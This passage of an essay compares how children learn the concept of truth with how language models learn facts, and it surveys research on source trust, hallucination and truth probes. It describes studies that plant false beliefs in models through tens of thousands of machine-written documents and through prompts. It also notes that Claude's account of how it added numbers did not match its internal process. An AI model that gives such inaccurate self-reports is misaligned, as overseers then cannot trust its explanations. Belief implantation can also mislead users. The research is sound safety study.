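The best-known test of that understanding uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for her marble. Children who say "in the basket" recognise that Sally's belief is now false. When Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith (1985) tried this with 27 typically developing children, aged about four and a half on average, 23 passed. Younger children tend to say that Sally will look in the box, where the marble really is. Henry Wellman and colleagues (2001) combined 178 studies of this kind and found that children aged two and a half were wrong more than 80 per cent of the time, while those aged three years and eight months were right about half the time.

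Experiments that measure where infants look suggest an earlier start. In a 2005 study by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, fifteen-month-olds watched an actor leave a toy in one place, then saw the toy move to another while she was absent. According to *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, the infants looked longer if she searched in the new place than if she searched where she had left it. They seemed to expect her to act on her outdated belief. Other researchers reported a similar result with thirteen-month-olds, who watched a caterpillar look for its food.

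Song and Baillargeon (2008), in *Infants' Reasoning About Others' False Perceptions*, tested whether 14.5-month-old infants understand that appearances can mislead someone. The infants first saw a woman choose a doll with blue pigtails over a toy skunk. Later the toys were in closed boxes, with a tuft of blue hair on the box that held the skunk. The infants seemed to expect the woman to mistake the tuft for the doll's hair and reach for the skunk's box.

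Psychologists disagree about how much such results show. Infants may predict what the actor will do without attributing a belief to the actor, using a simpler rule such as that people search for a thing where they last saw it. Some laboratories have also failed to reproduce the findings. But if the results hold up, infants understand something about other people's outdated information two years or more before most children can say where Sally will look.

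### Learning from being contradicted

Finding a biscuit tin empty may not be enough to give a child the concept of truth. She expected a biscuit, found none and stopped expecting one. A dog at an empty bowl does much the same, and neither has to think that the earlier expectation was false. To think that, the child has to keep in mind the claim that there was a biscuit in the tin after she has stopped believing it.

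Conversation gives her practice at this, because other people go on making the claim. If her brother insists that there are biscuits in the tin, she has to deal with his claim even though she has just looked. This suggests a rival to the argument from checkable cases:

1. Nobody needs the concept of truth just to change an expectation.
2. A person needs it to treat a claim as something that can be wrong, including a claim she does not accept herself.
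3. Children learn to treat claims in this way by asserting things, correcting other people and being corrected.
4. So the concept of truth comes from conversation.

Donald Davidson, whose work on interpretation Coady used to defend testimony, argued in 1982 that only creatures who communicate can have the idea of objective truth. On his account, when two speakers respond to the same thing and each notices how the other responds, they discover that one of them may be wrong about it. Huw Price (2003) emphasises disagreement. He imagines people who sincerely say what they believe but see nothing wrong when others say the opposite. One of them could say that the capital of Texas is Austin and another that it is Houston, and both could be content, like diners who ordered different dishes. Price thinks these people lack the concept of truth, which leads those who have it to treat a disagreement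 as a sign that somebody has made a mistake.

Infants seem to expect that telling someone the truth can correct a false belief. In *Can an agent's false belief be corrected by an appropriate communication?* (Song, Onishi and colleagues, 2008), eighteen-month-olds watched a person put a ball in a box and leave. A second person then moved the ball to a cup. The infants expected the first person to know where the ball was if the second person told her it was in the cup, but not if the second person only said that she liked the cup.

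Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, used a similar scene. After the second person said "The ball is in the cup!", infants looked longer when the first person reached for the box than when she reached for the cup. They did not if the second person had instead said "The ball and the cup!", which names both objects but does not give the ball's location. The infants had seen the ball go into the cup, so they could compare the words with what they had seen. They also had to follow one person correcting another, and the experiments cannot show which kind of understanding came first.

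Studies of deaf children help separate the effects of experience from those of conversation. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many grow up with little early access to sign language. Like other children, they see hidden toys and empty tins, but they miss much of the talk about them. Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal (1995) gave a version of the Sally test to 26 deaf children aged eight to thirteen, and only about a third passed. Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007) found that deaf children whose deaf parents had signed with them from the beginning did as well as hearing children. Deaf children with hearing parents lagged behind, even on versions of the test that required little language.

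Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found the same difficulty in deaf adults in Nicaragua. These adults had grown up with an early form of a new sign language that had few signs for thinking and believing. They did badly on false-belief tests but improved after learning more of these signs. The group was small, but its members had decades of experience of things not turning out as they expected.

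These studies are a serious problem for the view that children can get the concept of truth from looking alone. They test the understanding of false beliefs, which is only part of that concept. A deaf child who fails the Sally test may still protest when someone signs "duck" for a ball. But if failed expectations alone taught children that people's beliefs can differ from the facts, children aged eight or older should have learned it.

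Conversation is not enough either. If correction only meant that one person overruled another, a child would learn who wins arguments, not who is right. She also needs cases in which, for example, her older brother wins an argument about whether there are biscuits in the tin, and the tin turns out to be empty. Davidson's account allows for this, because his two speakers respond to a shared object. The evidence best fits a mixture of the two views, in which children learn the concept of truth by talking with other people about things they can all inspect.

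### From biscuits to Texas

Children accept some reports about unseen things long before they can explain Sally's mistake. In one experiment, infants learned the name of a toy and later heard that it had become wet while it was out of sight. Infants of 22 months could then pick out the toy by its wetness, which they had only heard about, but infants of 19 months could not. The argument from checkable cases suggests that children master the concept of truth where they can look and only then extend it to claims about distant things. That order may still be right about what depends on what, but it is a poor description of when children develop these abilities.

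Michael Dummett asked how a child who learns what "true" means from cases where people can find out comes to understand that a claim could be true even if nobody could ever find out. He doubted that people really understand this. He would have hesitated to say that there must be a truth about Austin's old name if every trace of the name had gone.

Children can learn from looking in a biscuit tin that looking does not make a claim true. Suppose a girl thinks there are biscuits in the tin, but opens it and finds none. The biscuits were already gone, so she would have been wrong even if she had never opened the lid. If she understands this, she has the idea that something can be so without anyone knowing it, and she can apply that idea to the name of a settlement as easily as to biscuits.

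Applying the concept of truth to the present capital of Texas raises a different difficulty, because a child has to understand that people can be right or wrong about something that other people have decided.

Games prepare children for this. When one child tags another in a playground, the second child is "it", although he looks no different. If he denies being "it", the others will tell him he is wrong. In a 2008 experiment, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught young children the rules of a new game, and three-year-olds often protested when a puppet broke the rules. A dispute about who is "it" is more like a dispute about the capital of Texas than a dispute about biscuits is. The players settle who is "it" by recalling what happened and the rules they learned by playing and talking with others.

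### What people mean by "true"

In the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess asked people with no training in philosophy what true things have in common. In a book published in 1938, he reported that their answers varied widely, much as philosophers' answers do. He found no single common-sense theory that philosophers could claim to be defending. If everyone learned the concept of truth by comparing words with things, one might instead expect people to define it as agreement with the facts.

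In 1944 Tarski mentioned a more striking result, in which only 15 per cent of a group of people agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, but 90 per cent agreed that a sentence such as "It is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. Tarski thought that most of the group had rejected the correspondence idea in philosophers' language but accepted it in plain words. A deflationist could answer that they had accepted only Tarski's sentence, which is all that deflationism requires.

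Robert Barnard and Joseph Ulatowski (2013) tested whether people think a claim's correspondence with the facts is enough to make it true. The answers varied with the context of the claim and differed between men and women. Barnard and Ulatowski saw this as consistent with Naess's findings and concluded that the ordinary notion of truth is fragmentary.

Kevin Reuter and Georg Brun (2022) found disagreement even about plain factual claims and concluded that "true" is ambiguous. People sometimes use it for claims that fit the facts and sometimes for claims that fit the rest of what the speaker has reason to believe. Suppose a woman said on 30 December 1910 that the capital of Oklahoma was Guthrie, because she had not heard about the act passed the day before. Her answer fitted everything she had learned, though it no longer fitted the facts. If Reuter and Brun are right, some people would call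 it true.

Such surveys provide little evidence about how children acquire the concept, since most participants are adults who learned it long ago. People who use a word well may also be bad at defining it, so the variety of definitions that Naess found does not prove that people have different concepts. Disagreement about particular cases is harder to dismiss in this way. The argument from checkable cases may explain one important use of "true", perhaps the earliest, but not every use.

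### A dispute among blog readers

In early 2024, readers of a blog post about detecting lies in AI models argued about where the concept of truth comes from. One commenter objected to the word "lie" partly because a liar has to know what truth is. The commenter thought that people usually learn that truth means correspondence with the world, and that a model with only text cannot learn this. The commenter was open to the idea that a model could acquire a concept of truth in another way, but wanted an argument for it. They also thought the problem might disappear for AI systems in robots.

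Another commenter denied that people learn truth as correspondence, arguing that children start using a word before anyone defines it for them and that people probably encounter the correspondence definition only in a philosophy class. The commenter added that people use "true" in far more ways than philosophers' definitions cover. The first commenter replied that small children learn words by seeing people apply them, and that they first see people apply "truth" where words correspond to things.

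The reply is a good one, because a child can learn from examples without hearing a definition. The studies of infants and small children give it some support, since many of the examples involve things that children can see, but the surveys support the second commenter's point that adults use the word in various ways. Even if children start with correspondence, that doesn't mean a model must. The first commenter later conceded this, suggesting that an AI might arrive at people's mature concepts by a different, more roundabout route.

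The blog's author went further and denied that human thoughts refer to the world in a special sense that a model's do not, since people and models all work with inputs and outputs. This overlooks the fact that the girl with the biscuit tin can open it, and so get an input that depends on whether her father was right. A system that only receives text cannot check in this way, although one that can run a search or operate a camera can.

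A third reader worried that researchers might mistake a model's inventiveness for lying. To avoid this, the reader suggested telling the model about an imaginary nation called Catulla, whose capital is Lisba, although liars often say it is Ovin. The model could then give a true or a false answer without making anything up.

Catulla is a useful example of how to learn the concept of truth, though the reader did not offer it as one. Nobody can visit the country, yet anyone who reads the description understands that the liars are wrong, because the text contains both the fact and the false claim. Newspaper corrections and detective stories contain the same contrast. But people who read them already have the concept, and the two commenters disagree about whether something could acquire it from such contrasts alone. Studies of children cannot settle this, because every child who has learned the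 concept from talking to other people has also been able to check some of what those people said.

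## How a language model learns a capital from text

Even quite small language models can name the capital of Texas, although they have no direct experience of it. Developers collect an enormous number of documents and train the model to predict how each one continues, one word or part of a word at a time, and the model learns the capital as a by-product.

### From next words to "Austin"

A new model's settings are random numbers, so its first predictions are useless. Suppose it has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and reaches a document that begins "The capital of Texas is". It gives every word about the same chance, including "Austin", which is the word that actually comes next. The training program then calculates a penalty, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right word:

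−ln(1/50,000) ≈ 10.8

The program works out how a tiny change to each setting would affect the penalty, shifts all the settings slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next word. Once the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.9, the penalty has fallen to about 0.1 and little is left to correct.

Training on a single sentence hardly changes the model. But the model uses the same settings for every document, so a change that improves its predictions for a list of capitals also tends to improve them for a dateline or the address on a permit form. Thousands of such passages change the settings in the same direction, so their small effects add up.

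The penalty does not depend on whether a document is true. Suppose 98 per cent of the passages that name a city after "the capital of Texas is" name Austin, and 2 per cent name Houston. The average penalty is lowest if the model gives Austin a probability of 0.98 and Houston 0.02. Training therefore teaches the model to match what people write, so it learns the facts only where people mostly get them right. After "the capital of Australia is", Sydney would get a higher probability than Houston does here, because more people make that mistake.

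Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains that some layers of a trained model carry information from earlier words, so that "Texas" at the start of a long sentence can affect the prediction at the end. Other layers seem to add related information about the words. The model does not store the entry "Texas: Austin" in a list, as a database would. Budding argues that it can still have tacit knowledge, meaning an internal structure that nobody can simply read off but that causes the right answers. In one experiment she discusses, researchers altered a model's stored link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris so that it led to Berlin. The model then also wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate, which would not have happened if it had only memorized one new sentence. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and notes that some philosophers would not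 call such a structure knowledge, since knowing a country's capital seems to require some idea of what a capital is.

At this stage the model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. If someone types "What is the capital of Texas?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Utah?", because such questions often appear in quizzes. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and reward it for answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. This training mainly changes which of its possible continuations the model produces, and teaches it little new geography.

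Further training can also teach a model to decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that next-word training encourages guessing, because the model must always predict something. After further training, the company's model Claude declined by default, unless internal activity associated with familiar names suppressed the refusal. Claude answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about "Michael Batkin", about whom it had no information. When the researchers artificially switched on the activity for known answers, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without this intervention if Claude recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. Radford's examinee made the opposite mistake, because he had learned the answer but thought he was guessing.

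### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A model might answer "Austin" only because it has memorised a sentence. To test whether a model does more than this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, completes the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude correctly continues with "Austin". A person would need to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

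The researchers built a stand-in for the model, replacing parts that are hard to interpret with 30 million "features". A feature is a unit that tends to become active for a recognisable idea, such as Texas or state capitals. They then traced which features made others more active. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital. The Texas features and this group together led to the answer "Austin".

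This map described the stand-in, so the researchers checked it by changing features inside Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features that push Claude to name a capital almost unchanged, and Claude named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features that push it to name a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with the features that represented California in a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Some swaps worked only when the researchers activated the new features more strongly, and in those cases the new place was not a US state.

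If Claude had only memorised the whole sentence, there would have been no Texas step to replace. The swap shows that it can combine the idea of a capital with different states, as a pupil who has learned all fifty can. But the researchers also found a shortcut alongside the two steps, so Claude's answer seems to come partly from working through Texas and partly from associating Dallas directly with Austin.

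Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. Even in those cases, they explained only a small part of what the model does. Their findings are therefore good evidence about how this model handles this prompt, but weaker evidence about models in general.

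The study also concerns how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin, not whether it has good grounds for either fact. If all of Claude's training documents had named Houston as the capital of Texas, the same two steps would presumably have led to "Houston".

### The documents behind an answer

The woman cannot say where she learned the capital, and asking a model would not reliably establish where it learned it either. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. But its internal activity showed one path estimating the rough total while another worked out the last digit. If a model said it had learned about Austin from an encyclopedia, it might likewise be giving the explanation a person would give. Schacter's patients probably did much the same when they said they had learned about Babe Ruth at school.

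Researchers have instead tried to find the sources of a model's answer by estimating how much the answer would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. In 2024 Laura Ruis and colleagues ranked five million documents this way. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions but seldom the answers to arithmetic problems. For arithmetic, the models seemed to draw more on documents that showed how to do similar calculations.

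In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues found that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence a model's answer. Many influential documents only strengthened general expectations, such as what kind of name usually follows a certain phrase. A page about the capital of Ohio could therefore help a model answer a question about Texas. The documents that stated a fact and those that influenced the answer overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the training text of its own open models for word-for-word matches with an answer. A match shows only that the model could have learned from that document.

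A language model may have no single source for the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. So many pages in its training data state this that removing any one of them would make no noticeable difference.

### Learning which sources to trust

Next-word training penalizes prediction errors in the same way whether the text is Paul's joke placemat or a constitution. A model might still learn to treat the two differently, because only a reliable document helps it predict other documents.

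*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with famous people and invented aliases. One training document might contain the statement that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and others the question of what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Each statement about an alias began with one of two meaningless six-letter tags. Statements with the first tag always fitted the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, those with the second never did, and nothing else indicated which tag was reliable.

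In a second round of training, the model saw only new statements about new aliases, each marked with one of the two tags. It then answered questions about an alias better if the statement had carried the reliable tag. It had learned more from the source with the better record, even though that round included no questions and answers to check either source against. The difference was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. On one test, the model did even better with a third tag it had never seen before, which the researchers could not explain.

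The preschoolers who preferred the accurate speaker's names for new objects did something similar. But they could see the ball and the duck, while the model could compare statements only with other text. It would have relied just as much on a large set of documents that agreed with each other and were all wrong.

### Forty thousand false documents

Later work tested this more directly by training models on false documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, the researchers had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. They then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web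 pages.

To test whether the model had learned more than the wording of the claim, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, the tasks included writing software for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The researchers also warned the model that its recent training had contained a falsehood and told it to rely on common sense. In another test, they had a second model argue with it for four turns. Most of the implanted claims held up. Letting a different model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer made little difference. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

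Training implanted claims much less securely when they contradicted basic knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, a model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The best predictor of whether training would implant a claim was the probability the model assigned to it beforehand. Claims about recent events were easier to implant, especially events after the model's original training ended.

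Slocum and colleagues did not test claims about the capital of Texas, but their results suggest that documents claiming it had always been Houston would not easily change a model's answer, because so much other text names Austin. Documents reporting that the legislature moved to Houston last spring probably would change it, since older references to Austin would not contradict them. A model must be able to learn from such reports, or it could never learn that Burundi's government moved to Gitega. But this means that false reports of a move could also change its answer.

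Models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well when the model had to apply the claim to another task. Although all 40,000 documents about cakes came from the same invented description and so amounted to one source, the additional documents still strengthened the model's confidence.

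The researchers also varied how trustworthy the documents looked. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to invented ones, and a third removed all such names. These changes made no real difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear. The effect was strongest when the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with each other.

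This result is compatible with the experiment on aliases because the two setups differed. In the alias experiment, one tag always went with statements that fitted the other documents and the other tag never did, so the model had reason to treat them differently. In the cake experiment, every document about the subject agreed, and trusting the less impressive ones carried no extra penalty. Ordinary web text is somewhere in between, because a page's style or publisher is only a rough guide to its reliability. Neither experiment shows how much a model learns from such clues in its original training.

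A model holds a false claim less firmly when the claim appears in the prompt, the text a user or developer gives it before it answers, than when it has trained on the claim. Llama could use a false claim from the prompt but often abandoned it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, went along with such a claim, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it treated the claim as its own knowledge in 9 per cent of answers. The researchers then trained it on documents about ten thousand other false claims, placing the relevant claim before each document. When they gave the trained model new claims in the same position, the figure rose to 86 per cent.

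A model can point to a claim that is still in its prompt, but like the woman, it usually has no record of where it learned an older fact. Training on false documents may also do other harm. Sutradhar and Roger report that models with a single implanted claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river called the Ondari.

### Facts that appear once

Implanting a false claim took thousands of documents, but many true facts appear in very few. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes some errors unavoidable for a model that has had only next-word training and always gives an answer. They considered facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be wrong about at least about 20 per cent of birthdays.

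If a birdwatcher has seen many of the species in her notebook only once, there are probably many others in the area that she has not yet seen. Similarly, the share of facts that occur only once in the training text indicates how many facts of that kind are missing from it. The model can only guess at a missing fact, and most guesses about birthdays are wrong.

Further training can reduce these errors by teaching the model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models discourage this, because they score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. A model that guesses will sometimes be right by luck and so score higher.

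State capitals are as arbitrary as birthdays, but there are only fifty of them and each appears in a vast number of documents, so this argument gives no reason to expect errors about them. It gives more reason to expect errors about who counted the ballots in a particular Texas county in 1876, which perhaps one document records. Frequent mention can mislead a model when a fact has changed or a mistake is popular. Decades of documents name Bujumbura as the capital of Burundi, and a model has to give more weight to the smaller number of recent ones that name Gitega.

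### Choosing between sources in the prompt

Many current models can search the web. The pages they find become part of the prompt, and those pages may disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models consistently preferred claims from sources with a higher reputation, but that repeating a claim from a less reputable source could reverse the preference. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent this, though additional training taught models to disregard repetition. Without that training, a model that found the same mistake on five websites might treat the repetition as confirmation, like Wittgenstein's man who buys several copies of the same newspaper to check that what it says is true.

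A source's reputation also affects the confidence models express. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, science questions with evidence that contained the correct answer. Both models reported more confidence when the evidence came from an authoritative source than when it came from an anonymous post, but their answers were not always more accurate.

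### River forecasts and river spirits

The girl trusted her teacher about Texas partly because the teacher had been right about rivers. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested how far six language models extend trust from one subject to another in this way. The models came from five developers and included GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and two versions of Claude. They read about a fictional village where two men forecast the river's level each week for twenty weeks. One man was right 18 times and the other 10 times. Each man then endorsed explanations of events in the village, for example that a recurring fever came from conditions in the goat pens, or that it came from the spirits of the burial ground.

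All six models gave more weight to the better forecaster when the question was about another river forecast. Five also did so for hidden natural causes such as the goat pens, rating a claim 18 to 30 points higher on a 100-point scale if he endorsed it than if the other man did. For spirits, the difference was never more than 6 points. Llama gave his forecasting record almost no weight for either kind of cause.

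The models may have treated river forecasts as irrelevant to spirits, or they may have considered spirits so unlikely that no one's word could make much difference. To test which, Guan asked the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where people take spirits to exist. The spirit claims then started much higher on the scale. For GPT-5 and both versions of Claude, the better record still raised the spirit claims by only 5 to 9 points, compared with about 25 for natural causes, which favours the first explanation. For Alibaba's Qwen, the gap disappeared, which favours the second.

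The forecaster's explanation of his success also mattered. In the original version, all six models gave his record less weight on natural causes if he said a river spirit told him the levels than if he said he read a marked post in the water, though his forecasts were equally accurate in both cases. A reductionist like Fricker could approve, because on that view a hearer should ask whether a speaker's method suits the subject. But for two of the models, an unexplained intuition lowered the weight about as much as the spirit did, so they may have been reacting to the lack of a method anyone could check.

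No people judged the events in the village, but two other studies in the paper compare models with people. In the first, models rated the credibility of obscure, meaningless statements that Guan attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. In earlier research across 24 countries, people had rated such statements 4.34 out of 7 on average when they came from a scientist and 3.69 when they came from a guru. The models answered as themselves and as 301 of the original participants, using descriptions of those people. They rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of the twelve comparisons and the two sources about equally in the others. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the spiritual leader's credibility fell in every comparison, and the models usually rated the scientist higher.

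In the second comparison, people rated their confidence in one of their own religious or scientific beliefs, then imagined a trusted expert calling the mechanism behind it "a mystery". Their confidence fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale for religious beliefs and by 1.13 for scientific ones. When models answered as the same people, their confidence ratings fell by between 1.01 and 1.58 points for scientific beliefs but hardly changed for religious ones.

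In both comparisons, the models separated spiritual from scientific matters more sharply than people did. This may be because they learned from text in which writers often accept mystery in religion but treat it in science as a gap to fill. Ma and colleagues similarly suggested that people learn how much confidence a subject deserves from how others talk about it. Another possibility is that developers' later training teaches models to treat religious beliefs with special respect. The materials were also limited, with only two statements of each kind in the first comparison and eight pairs of explanations in the village. Guan suggests comparing the same model before and after its later training, which would help show where the difference comes from.

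## Whether a model separates the true from the commonly said

A language model that gives Austin as the capital of Texas may have something like a notion of how things are, in which Austin is the capital, or it may only have learned what people say. Its answer is the same in both cases, because Austin is the capital and nearly everyone who writes about it says so.

Suppose that a model that tracks the truth, when asked for the capital of Texas, would answer "Austin" 99 per cent of the time, and so would a model that tracks common opinion. Someone who thought the two kinds of model equally likely before hearing the answer "Austin" should still think so afterwards. A perfect score on all fifty capitals wouldn't change the odds either, because reference works list the other forty-nine correctly too.

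### Cases that would separate them

A useful test needs a statement on which the truth and common opinion differ, such as a popular error. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes how early language models answered when asked what happens if you break a mirror. A weak model said that the mirror breaks, while a more advanced one said that you get seven years of bad luck. The advanced model's answer was a good prediction of how such a text continues, but the model might well have called it a superstition if asked whether it was true.

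State capitals offer few errors of this kind. Most of the MIT students failed to deny that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the books and websites a model learns from generally name Harrisburg. Researchers also cannot test a model on a popular error until someone has discovered that it is false. By then corrections have usually been published, so a model that answers correctly may be repeating what a better-informed minority wrote.

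Stories provide another kind of case, since a character can believe something that is false in the story. A third kind is a fact that no writer has stated. In the Texas vote of 1872, Austin received 15,458 more votes than Houston and Waco together, and perhaps nobody had worked this out. A model that gave the right figure would not be repeating common opinion, but it would have calculated the figure from totals that people wrote down. If the officials had miscounted, its answer would be wrong too.

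### Cookies that are no longer there

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that predicting text rewards a model for learning a notion of reality distinct from opinion. In his example, a mother bakes cookies and all her children say they want to eat the ones in the kitchen. They don't know that their father has already eaten them. The text stops as the children walk into the kitchen. A model that went by the children's opinion would predict that they find cookies, but GPT-4 correctly continued that they find none. The argument runs roughly as follows:

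1. A model in training has to predict what the people in a text will do and say next.
2. This often depends on how things are, even when those people believe something else.
3. The model could learn separate rules for every story, lie and mistake, or it could learn one reality and treat these as small departures from it.
4. The second way is simpler and predicts better.
5. So a model has good reason to learn a notion of reality that differs from what people believe.

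Gwern supports the fourth step by pointing out that even fantasy stories change only a few rules. Water is still wet in them, and fire usually still burns.

Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no notion of truth or falsehood, because it only models which words are likely to follow others. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict words. Whether a given model does so is then largely a question for experiments.

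One objection to the cookie example is that the narrator has told the reader about the father. The model has to separate what the children believe from what the narrator says, but the narrator's statement is also testimony, and ordinary documents have no narrator who is always right. Gwern can answer that later events partly make up for the lack of such a narrator. If newspapers confidently predict that voters will move the capital to Houston and the voters choose Austin, the next day's papers will report the actual result. A model that expects later text to reflect what happened will predict those papers better than one that relies on the forecasts. This works only for mistakes that somebody eventually discovers. If all writers share an error and never discover it, training rewards the model for repeating it.

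In the same discussion, another participant pointed out that models also have to predict what people write about Catholic theology and vampires, where it helps to know the shared beliefs. The participant doubted that a model would store such beliefs in a recognisably different way from facts.

Even if a model has a notion of truth, that notion may not control what the model says. Next-word training teaches a model to match what people write, so it may repeat their mistakes even if it represents them as mistakes. Its answers are therefore a poor guide to whether it has a notion of truth, which is one reason researchers have looked at its internal activity instead.

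### How a truth probe works

While a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. A truth probe is a simple classifier meant to detect from one of these lists whether the model treats the sentence as true. To build one, researchers write many statements, label each true or false, and run them through the model. They usually record the numbers at the end of each statement, because by then the model has processed all the words. They train the probe on only these numbers and the labels, then test it on new statements.

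Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the lists for true statements averaged (4, 2) and those for false statements (1, 2), the second number would not help tell them apart. The probe could classify a new statement as true whenever the first number was above 2.5, which is halfway between 1 and 4. In a real model the lists contain thousands of numbers, and the difference between the two averages is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, which researchers call a truth direction.

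Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported good results with somewhat more complicated probes in 2023. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for a version of Meta's LLaMA, they correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts, a subject absent from their training data. But on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Training on some negated statements raised this to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not".

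### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

In *The Geometry of Truth*, published later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark made a stronger case that models have a truth direction. They used simple, uncontroversial statements, including 1,496 about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". But they also found that in LLaMA-13B, the direction from false to true city statements was roughly at right angles to the direction for the negated versions. A probe trained on both statements and their opposites worked better on other subjects.

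Probes also transferred between very different subjects. Those trained only on comparisons of numbers were right at least 92 per cent of the time about what Spanish words mean in English. It is hard to see what these two kinds of statement could share except being true or false, or some closely related property.

To test whether the model used this direction, Marks and Tegmark changed the model's activity while it labelled statements as true or false. In the most successful experiment, the model at first gave true statements a 77 per cent probability of being true. After they shifted its activity towards "false", it gave the same statements a 92 per cent probability of being false. The probe had therefore found something that affected the model's answers.

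They also checked whether the probes only detected likely text. LLaMA-13B's most likely continuation of "China is not a country in" was "Asia", which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text were generally poor at recognising truth. But shifting the model's activity along one of their directions still had some effect, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. The best truth direction scored 0.95.

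This control rules out "commonly said" only in the sense of likely wording. A probe could still respond to whether people believe the claim, since nobody believes that China is outside Asia, however naturally the words follow each other. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the statements they tested cannot separate truth from what is widely believed.

### True, or true and commonly believed

Levinstein and Herrmann had explained why this is so hard to avoid. Their argument can be set out like this:

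1. To train a probe, researchers need statements that they can label with confidence.
2. Informed people generally believe the true ones, and textbooks generally contain them.
3. So "true" and "true and commonly believed" fit the labels equally well.
4. So a probe that detects the second property would do as well in training and testing as one that detects truth.

They compare the probe to a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The program may have learned to recognise grass instead of cows. A photograph of a cow on a beach would test this, but a similar test of the probe needs a statement that is certainly true and that informed people don't believe, which is much harder to find.

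Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing". If two labels match on every training example, fitting a probe to one is the same calculation as fitting it to the other. For example, if a list of capitals has identical columns for "true" and "what textbooks say", adding more capitals on which the columns agree cannot show which of them the probe has learned. To distinguish them, the training examples have to include some on which the columns differ.

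In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed another approach, which needs no labels. It looks for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as their probabilities of being true should. Levinstein and Herrmann object that many other properties pass this test. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to one. When they tried the method on simple sentences, the probes were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, usually because the probes had learned to detect the word "not".

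### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe whose only answers are "true" and "false" also has to classify statements the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third answer, "neither". Their examples of such statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested sixteen models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

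They criticise three assumptions behind earlier probes:

- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale.
- The researchers' labels match what the model has learned. A map shows that Bissau is not in Congo, but the model may never have met the name.
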